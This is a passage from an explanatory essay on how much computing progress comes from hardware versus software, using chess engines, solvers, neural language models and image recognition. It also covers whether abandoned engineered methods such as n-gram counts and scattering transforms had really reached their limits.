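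Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied algorithms instead of complete programs. They collected 113 *algorithm families* from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family is a group of methods that solve the same problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the problem got larger. For example, a simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, while merge sort takes about n × log₂ n. Merge sort is therefore about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

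| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families barely improved, even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because researchers found ways to keep the number of steps from growing exponentially.

Better algorithms can also make faster hardware more useful. On a computer four times as fast, the simple sorting method handles a list twice as long in the same time, but merge sort handles one nearly four times as long. Logic solvers show the same kind of positive interaction. The survey would miss most of the progress in those solvers, though, because clause learning made many practical formulas much easier to solve without removing the exponential worst case.

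### Why the chess figures disagree

hippke got the 23% figure by running Rebel 6, an unchanged 1990s chess program, on a modern machine. Thompson and colleagues instead compared programs running on the hardware of their own time. A chess program from 2010 differs from one from 1980 in both its computer and its code, so their estimate of hardware's contribution includes any software progress made over the same period.

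An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years and each doubling adds 40 points to any program's rating. Programmers add another 20 points a year with better code:

| Year | Computing power | Points from hardware | Points from software | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2000 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 2080 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 2160 |
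| 6 | 8 | 120 | 120 | 2240 |

A line fitted to the ratings and the computing power rises 80 points per doubling of computing power and explains 100% of the variation, but hardware supplied only half of the rating gain.

The real data are open to the same problem because computing power grew so steadily. In Thompson and colleagues' results, the calendar year explains 88% of the variation in chess programs' computing power and 98% in the US weather service's. Anything else that improved steadily over those years could have fitted the ratings nearly as well. Go software improved in bigger jumps, with Monte Carlo search in 2006 and neural networks about a decade later. That may be why computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go performance.

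Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, crediting "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)" with at least half of all improvement. They also argue that more computing power causes better results, since engineers test this directly. The US weather service, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a machine twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such tests show that more computing power helps, but they don't show that an unchanged chess program would gain 242 points from ten times as much.

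Grace had found the same flaw in an older argument. Levy and Newborn supported the rule of 200 points per ply by showing that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace points out that their argument works only if software made almost no progress in those eleven years.

Thompson and colleagues' line predicts a gain of 557 points from a 200-fold increase in speed, but Rebel gained only 274. Part of the shortfall may come from Rebel's much shorter thinking time in the modern test. Much of the rest probably comes from software changes that other programs received and Rebel did not.

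The two studies also cover different periods. The regression goes back to 1957, and as late as 1980 a doubling of speed added perhaps 100 points. The comparison of Rebel on old and new machines covers only later decades, when a doubling added less. Hardware's share of the improvement over the whole history of computer chess is therefore probably well above 23%, even if 88% is too high.

A rough calculation supports Grace's middle figure. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, or doubled about every 26 months. Grace quotes a forum estimate of 60 points per doubling. At that rate, hardware would have added 28 of the 50 points that programs gained each year.

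### Software written for bigger computers

Some improvements to a program are useful only on a fast computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided chess progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure how much the third mattered.

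One example of such adaptation is the search trick of letting the opponent move twice in a row. It saves time by searching some positions less deeply, and a program can use it more aggressively if its main search is already deep. A developer of the program Crafty noted in the forum thread *harware vs software advances* (Corbit, bob and Don, 2010) that an aggressive version would have been dangerous in 1990, when programs searched about 5 plies.

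Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In one, the old program runs on the computer it was written for, and the experimenter reduces the new program's computing power until the two are equally strong. This measures how much better the new software is at the old program's task. It may understate progress, because few programmers still work on software for such slow machines.

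In the other match, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter gives the old program more computing power until it catches up. This measures both the improvement in software and the software's adaptation to bigger computers.

Suppose, as Christiano did, that the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's power to match the old level of play, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the modern level. New software then reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 100 at the old level and 10,000 at the modern level. The extra factor of 100 is adaptation. On a plot of rating against the logarithm of computing power, each factor is the horizontal distance between the two programs' curves at that level of play. If the curves are parallel, the distances are equal and there is no adaptation.

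Recent versions of Stockfish fit this pattern, since Stockfish 14 needed a larger multiple of Stockfish 17's time to match it in longer games.

Christiano later used hippke's rating curves to make a rough comparison with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A team could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on computing if it had used Stockfish 8, released in 2016, or far more than 1,000 times less if it had run Fritz on modern hardware. By this estimate, hardware progress reduced the cost of reaching the 1995 level of play more than software progress did.

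The answer reverses for reaching the 2015 level. Christiano concluded that more computing power could not realistically bring the old software that far, so the software improvements matter far more.

Christiano used Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, to leave out the computing power used in development. Some of the 50-fold gain from software still depended on newer hardware, because volunteers' computers had tested the changes to Stockfish's code.

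### What determines the split

The shares of the gain that came from software and hardware depend on the target level of performance, in optimization solvers as well as in chess. On mixed-integer problems, software gave a 50-fold gain and hardware about 20-fold, but the software figure covers only problems that both old and new solvers could finish. Software mattered far more on the many problems that the old solvers could not finish.

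The split between hardware and software gains depends on the time span. hippke attributed 30 to 50% of Stockfish's progress over eight years to hardware, but only 23% of the progress since Rebel, about a quarter of a century earlier. One would expect hardware's share to be smaller over a longer span if an old program gains less from each further doubling of computing power while programmers keep writing better ones. Suppose that the best program gains a steady 50 points a year and computing power doubles every two years. The first doubling gives the old program 60 points, and each later doubling gives it 87% of the previous gain, as in the Houdini experiment. After 8 years, hardware alone has added 197 of 400 points, or 49%. After 24 years, it has added 375 of 1,200 points, or 31%.

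The split between hardware and software gains depends on how their interaction, the extra gain from having both, is counted. In the logic-solver contest, hardware's share of the extra formulas solved is 16% if the interaction is counted as software and 73% if it is counted as hardware. Grace's method of subtracting the hardware contribution mostly counts it as software, while Thompson and colleagues' regression mostly counts it as hardware.

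Programmers also disagree about how to divide credit between hardware and software. In the 2010 forum thread, Crafty's developer argued that gains from rewriting a program to use new hardware should count as hardware gains. Don, who developed the chess program Komodo, replied that such rewriting was difficult software work and should count as software. Crafty's developer then suggested a compromise in which hardware would get two-thirds of the credit when programmers adapt existing code to a new machine, and programmers would get two-thirds when they add a new idea that older machines were too slow to use.

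Estimates of how much faster computers had become since 1995 differed. Crafty had gone from 30,000 positions a second to about 27 million, a 900-fold increase. Don preferred a factor of 100, based on how much faster an unchanged copy of Rebel ran. Crafty's figure included all eight cores of the newer machine and years of changes to the code, while Don's measured old code on one core.

### Which fields researchers measure

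These comparisons are easiest to make in fields with a long record of clear scores, and such fields may have improved unusually fast. Grace warns that people tend to write about algorithms after the algorithms have made impressive progress. Planned competitions are better evidence than examples chosen afterwards, but they may also exaggerate progress because developers concentrate on whatever the competition measures.

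The measured improvement in logic solvers depends heavily on which formulas are chosen. In a retrospective collection that Grace cites, the time to solve one formula fell from 30 minutes in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001, while another remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds throughout the period. Neither is representative of the improvement Grace found in the competitions, which was 5 to 15% a year.

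Sherry and Thompson make a similar criticism of a 2010 report by US presidential science advisers. The report said that algorithms had improved far more than processors in many areas, but its evidence came from linear optimization solvers, one of the most successful cases of algorithmic improvement.

The surveys also contain little evidence about programs that applied a fixed set of human-written rules, which have no hardware gain to measure. Chess programs, solvers and weather models can show that some engineered methods kept benefiting from hardware, but they are not a representative sample.

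### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers usually measure software gains in neural networks by how much less computation newer software needs to match an older model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4 times a year because spending is also rising. With better algorithms included, it estimates total growth of about 10 times a year, which implies a factor of about 2.5 from software.

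*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post by Epoch AI, gives a higher estimate of the gains from software alone, about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

The uncertainty arises partly because computing power and software improved together, as they did in chess. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that gains attributed to software may have come from, or depended on, more computing power. The chess regression has the opposite problem, since it counts software gains as hardware gains.

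Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments on small models accounted for a factor of less than 10. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100 at small scale.

Many of the missing gains appeared only in extrapolations to larger models. At the scale of 2023, the gains that could be accounted for came to a factor of 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer and better balancing network size against the amount of training text supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. However, Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the computation used in the experiments.

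Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If developers keep training the same transformer with more computation, its advantage over an LSTM grows every year, although nobody has improved the software. Software progress is zero if the transformer is compared with an earlier copy of itself. Gains that grow with the size of the computer therefore occur in both learned methods and engineered ones such as logic solvers.

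Better training data may explain much of the remaining progress in neural networks, and some of that data comes from larger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from a larger network called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, but the 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT.

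## Flat curve or abandoned research

When researchers abandon a method, the field stops recording gains from better software and hardware, even if the method could have kept improving. To tell a real limit from neglect, one has to check whether the method was still improving before they left and whether it improves when someone returns to it.

### What each explanation predicts

If a method's curve was flat, its gains should have been weak even while many people were still working on it, before the rival arrived. They should also be weak if someone later gives the method far more data or computing power. If researchers instead abandoned a method that could still improve, its gains should have been steady until they left, then stopped, and should resume if the method is revived.

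When a hand-engineered system stops improving after its field switches to learned methods, the cause could be a flat curve or abandoned research. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, for instance, did not improve after 2020, but its developers had frozen it. Zhu and colleagues measured near-saturation in object detectors while part models still led the field, so their result is better evidence of a flat curve.

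People usually leave a method gradually, which can look just like diminishing returns. In this invented example, every researcher adds a tenth of a point a year:

| Year | Researchers | Points gained that year | Researcher-years so far | Points gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 70 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 75 | 7.5 |

Plotted against the calendar, the method levels off. Plotted against researcher-years, it follows a straight line.

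Researchers can have good reasons to leave a method that is still improving. Suppose an old method scores 60 and gains 1 point per researcher-year, while a new one scores 55 and gains 4. After one researcher-year the old method still leads, 61 to 59, so a team with only one to spend should stay with it. After ten, the new method leads 95 to 70, so a team with ten should switch at once, even though the new method is still behind. A mass departure therefore shows that researchers expected more from the rival, but it is weak evidence that the old method had stopped improving.

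### Disk drives and sailing ships

Historians of technology have argued over the same problem in industry. They often describe a technology's progress as an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near some limit. A manager who sees the curve flatten is supposed to look for a replacement.

In a 1992 study of disk-drive components, the business scholar Clayton Christensen found that one firm seemed to reach the limit of a technology, but another firm kept working on the same technology and passed that point. A firm's results may level off because it expects a limit and puts less work into the old component.

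The Cambridge speech team's results would also have looked like a limit of Gaussian mixtures if the team had stopped before enlarging them.

Some historians argue that old technologies improve faster when a rival threatens them. They call this the *sailing ship effect*, after the improvements shipbuilders supposedly made to sailing ships in the nineteenth century in response to competition from steamships. If the effect is common, a plateau in an old technology's performance before the rival arrived may only mean that people were putting little effort into improving it.

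The evidence for the sailing ship effect is disputed, even for sailing ships. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, reviewed the maritime history and quantitative evidence and found no such effect. A statistical analysis published in 2023 did find it. Howells (2000), in *The response of old technology incumbents to technological competition*, defines the effect as a deliberate acceleration of work on the old technology in response to a radical substitute. By that definition, an old technology that keeps improving after a rival appears shows the effect only if it improves faster than before because of the rival.

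ECMWF made an unusually successful upgrade to its physical weather model in November 2024, after learned systems had taken the lead on many scores. The timing fits the sailing ship effect, in which competition from a new technology spurs improvements in the old one, but ECMWF had been upgrading its model for decades and might have made the same changes anyway.

### The hardware lottery

Researchers may also abandon a method because it doesn't suit the computers they have. Hooker (2020) coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

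Hooker's main example is neural networks, a learned method. They spent decades out of favour while researchers lacked suitable hardware, and succeeded once graphics processors could train them quickly. Hooker worries that specialized chips now make it more expensive to try anything else. For example, capsule networks, a newer design, run poorly on chips built for standard networks.

A method's performance curve could be flat on one kind of machine and steep on another. If so, rerunning an old method on hardware designed for a competing method would not be a fair test.

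In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe how the advantage can reinforce itself. Modern AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so researchers turn their problems into such multiplications. Chip designers then specialize the chips further for the methods researchers use. They don't support an idea that needs different hardware because nobody uses it, and the lack of support keeps researchers from taking it up.

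The same post gives the opposing view, which it draws from Sutton's essay. On this view, deep learning "won fair and square" because it produced better results with more hardware. The blog post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) also argues that successful methods are not arbitrary, because they adapt general principles of intelligence, shared by brains, to the machines available. It points out that almost all machine-learning research before 2012 used ordinary processors, yet the field then moved to graphics processors. Its author admits to stating the case more strongly than they believe it.

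Researchers also have some influence over the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would help create a market for the chips.

In at least two of the fields covered here, a poor fit with the hardware does not explain why the engineered method lost. In 2012, Gaussian mixtures were easier to train on large clusters than neural networks were, but they made more errors. Stockfish's neural evaluation beat the handcrafted one on ordinary processors, which had suited handcrafted evaluation for decades.

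Linear programming fits Hooker's idea better. Interest in PDHG grew because graphics processors run it well, although it is less accurate than older methods. But PDHG is also an engineered method, so the hardware gave an advantage to one human-designed method over another.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model what would have happened with different hardware. It is also hard to model what would have happened with different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that researchers sometimes think a method is superior because of the benchmarks they happen to use.

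### Counting words again

The n-gram language model, which translation researchers mostly limited to sequences of five words, is the best revival to test. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed that limit and indexed 5 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), more than twice as much text as Google had used in 2007.

To predict the next token, their program finds the longest ending of the preceding text that also occurs in the collection, then counts which tokens follow it there. Suppose the longest such ending is "was educated at Trinity", which occurs 20 times, 15 of them followed by "College". The program gives "College" a probability of 0.75. If the phrase had never occurred, the program would have dropped "was" and looked for "educated at Trinity".

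A table of all five-token sequences in 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and the table grows very quickly as the sequences get longer. Liu and colleagues avoided such tables by sorting every position in the text according to the tokens that follow it. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. The index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes 10 terabytes. One machine with 128 processor cores built it in about two days, and looking up a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

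The program predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for a five-token model. A prediction counted as correct if the program gave the actual next token a probability above 50%. Both models used the same 360 billion tokens, so the whole improvement came from allowing longer sequences. When the program found a match for at least the last 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

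Liu and colleagues also mixed the counts with neural language models:

P(next token) = λ × P(counts) + (1 − λ) × P(neural network)

They chose the weight λ on separate text, with a different value for cases where the collection contained only one possible next token. They scored the mixture by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. These are the results for Llama-2, a family of neural models from 2023:

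| Neural model | Alone | With counts from 0.36 trillion tokens | With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
| 13 billion parameters | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| 70 billion parameters | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

With the larger collection, the smallest network almost matched one ten times its size. Even the largest network closed 19% of the gap between its perplexity and the perfect score of 1.

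To see how the benefit depended on data, Liu and colleagues repeatedly halved the smaller collection, down to 1/256 of its original size. The benefit grew roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, although the smallest collections didn't help on one kind of text. As the abandonment explanation predicts, the method was still gaining from more data years after most researchers had left it.

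However, the revival changed the method as well as the scale. A five-token model given the same text would have done much worse. The curve also shows the performance of the mixture rather than the counts alone. On its own, the counting program would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur.

The gains were also much smaller on new text. On Wikipedia articles written after both collections ended, the counts closed 0 to 6% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter network, compared with 23% on the main test. Choosing the weight separately for each prediction raised this to between 3 and 20%. Some of the main result may therefore come from test passages that also occur in the collection. Liu and colleagues removed a document only if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the test data, so documents with less overlap could remain.

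The mixture's better predictions did not lead to better writing, either. In preliminary experiments, it sometimes produced a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic. Liu and colleagues concluded that the mixture was not ready to replace neural models.

### Fixed image features on ImageNet

Computer vision has had a similar revival. A *scattering transform* describes an image using filters designed by mathematicians rather than learned from data. Researchers can use it to study how much of an image recognizer has to be learned.

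The filters are *wavelets*, small wave patterns that each respond to detail of a certain size and direction. If x is the image, ψ a wavelet, φ a blurring filter and ⋆ the operation of applying a filter across the image, the first two sets of features are:

S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

Blurring makes the features less sensitive to small shifts of the object but loses detail. The second set applies more wavelets before blurring to recover some of that detail.

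The first set has 32 features, one for each combination of 4 sizes and 8 directions. The second set combines a wavelet with a larger one, which gives 6 pairs of sizes and 64 pairs of directions, or 384 features. The blurred image adds one more, making 417 for each of the three colours, or 1,251 at each position.

In an encouraging early experiment, *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found that two layers of scattering, with no learning, were about as accurate on a small collection of photographs as the first two layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

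ImageNet itself was much harder. The next table combines results from *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) and *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019). AlexNet is the neural network that led the field in 2012, and ResNets are later, deeper networks. Fisher vectors summarise hand-designed descriptions of small image patches, and were a leading method before AlexNet.

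| System | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, simple linear classifier | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Scattering, neural classifier | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Fisher vectors, neural classifier | 55.6% | 78.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| Scattering, three learned layers, neural classifier | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Scattering, learned dictionary, neural classifier | 59.2% | 81.0% |
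| Scattering, shortened ResNet | – | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152 | – | 94.1% |

The *dictionary* in the sixth row is a learned set of typical feature patterns. The program describes each part of the image with as few of these patterns as possible, which removes much of the irrelevant detail.

The fixed features did badly by themselves, and even with a neural classifier they were much less accurate than AlexNet. They caught up only when researchers put more learned layers on top. With a shortened ResNet, they were about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) reports that a later model based on scattering also matched ResNet-18, though by then the best fully learned networks were much more accurate.

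Fisher vectors also improved after most researchers had moved on. In 2011, several Fisher vector models combined had included the right answer in their five guesses 74.3% of the time. In 2015, the version with a neural classifier reached 78.4%, less than a percentage point behind AlexNet. So the older features had not reached their limit in 2011, but improving their accuracy took a learned component.

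A small experiment in *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) tested more directly whether fixed features level off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, doubling the number of filters for each size from 8 to 16, which takes more computation, made the fixed version less accurate. The same change improved accuracy when the filters were learned from data, although that version also stopped improving at about 14 to 16 filters.

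More data can make part of the human design unnecessary. In *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018), a learned network on ImageNet was about equally accurate with and without the second set of scattering features. But Oyallon and colleagues found that scattering followed by a learned network beat fully learned networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10. Both results fit Chung's sketch, in which built-in structure is most useful when resources are scarce.

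These experiments support a flat curve more than the n-gram revival does. But scattering was never the dominant method in image recognition, and with a neural classifier it scored well below Fisher vectors. Its weak results therefore don't show how much the leading methods of 2011 could have improved.

### Hybrids and the missing counts

Most of these revivals are hybrids, so it is hard to say whether an engineered method came back. The n-gram counts were useful mainly as an addition to a neural network, and scattering needed learned layers. A hybrid may keep the old framework and replace one part, as Stockfish did when it kept its search, or it may keep only an old part within a new framework.

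Replacing one part of a system at a time can show which part limited it, as when IBM's researchers gave learned features to ordinary mixture models for speech. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) did something similar in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, using an 11-layer network. Each layer applies fixed wavelets and then mixes their outputs. They asked people to match groups of images that the network's features had sorted, a task where guessing would score 50%. People scored 68% when the mixing was random, 87% when the network had learned the mixing from 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and 96% when the features came from an ordinary network trained on all of ImageNet.

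Sometimes this separation doesn't work. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a neural network that starts as an exact scattering transform. Training can then change its filters and let them combine colours, which the original transform keeps separate. The network gradually changes from an engineered method into a learned one, so there is no obvious point at which to stop crediting its mathematical design.

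Hybrid systems also make it hard to count how many people stopped working on hand-engineered methods. A programmer who improved Stockfish's search after 2020 was still doing engineered work, but was no longer improving the handcrafted evaluation.

The available counts of research effort are poor. Machine translation has the clearest record, but its annual contest shows only how quickly teams switched to neural systems, not how many people or hours went into each method. Fishtest records the games that Stockfish's volunteers run, but there seems to be no published breakdown of that effort among the handcrafted evaluation, the network and the search.

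For speech recognition and object detection, there appear to be no counts of developers or papers from both before and after the switch. The PASCAL detection contest ended in 2012, just before R-CNN, so its list of entrants can't show who left. ECMWF's regular upgrades show that people still work on the physical model, but not whether their number has grown or shrunk.

Counting the papers that mention a method would not fully show whether researchers had abandoned it. A paper on neural translation may describe a phrase-based system only as a baseline, but a search for the term would count the paper as work on the old method. Someone would have to read the papers and record which system the researchers had tried to improve.

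### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would give both methods equal effort, data and computing power after the crossover. Chess would suit this test because the old programs still run and games give a clear score.

One team would start from the last fully handcrafted Stockfish and another from the first neural version. The organizers would assign developers at random and give each team the same number of hours and test games. The handcrafted team could let a computer tune the weights in its formula, as Stockfish's developers always had, but people would have to write the terms.

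Every few months, the organizers would run each team's starting version and newest version on at least three amounts of computing power. This would show whether the starting version's curve was flat and whether further work had raised the curve or made it steeper.

If the handcrafted team worked hard for several years and gained almost nothing at any hardware speed, that would be strong evidence of a limit. If it kept gaining as fast as Stockfish had before 2020, the plateau happened because researchers abandoned the method. The team might also keep improving while falling further behind, in which case the researchers who left made a sensible choice even though the old method could still improve.

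The early results could mislead, because a neglected program may improve quickly at first as its developers borrow several years of ideas from other programs. The handcrafted team could also study what the neural network had learned and write it into the formula by hand, which developers before 2020 could not have done. The organizers would have to decide in advance whether to allow that.

In other fields, researchers would also have to make the choice of hardware fair. Giving both teams graphics processors would favour whichever method ran better on them, so it would be better to give each team the same budget and let it choose its own hardware. For translation, the phrase-based team would need the same extra single-language text as the neural team, since the phrase-based system's language model could learn from it.

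Coding agents might now make such a trial affordable, since they have already improved satisfiability solvers at modest cost. Using the same agent on both sides would remove differences in skill and enthusiasm between the teams. The trial could still favour neural networks, because the recent papers and code used to train the agent may cover them far more thoroughly than handcrafted evaluation.
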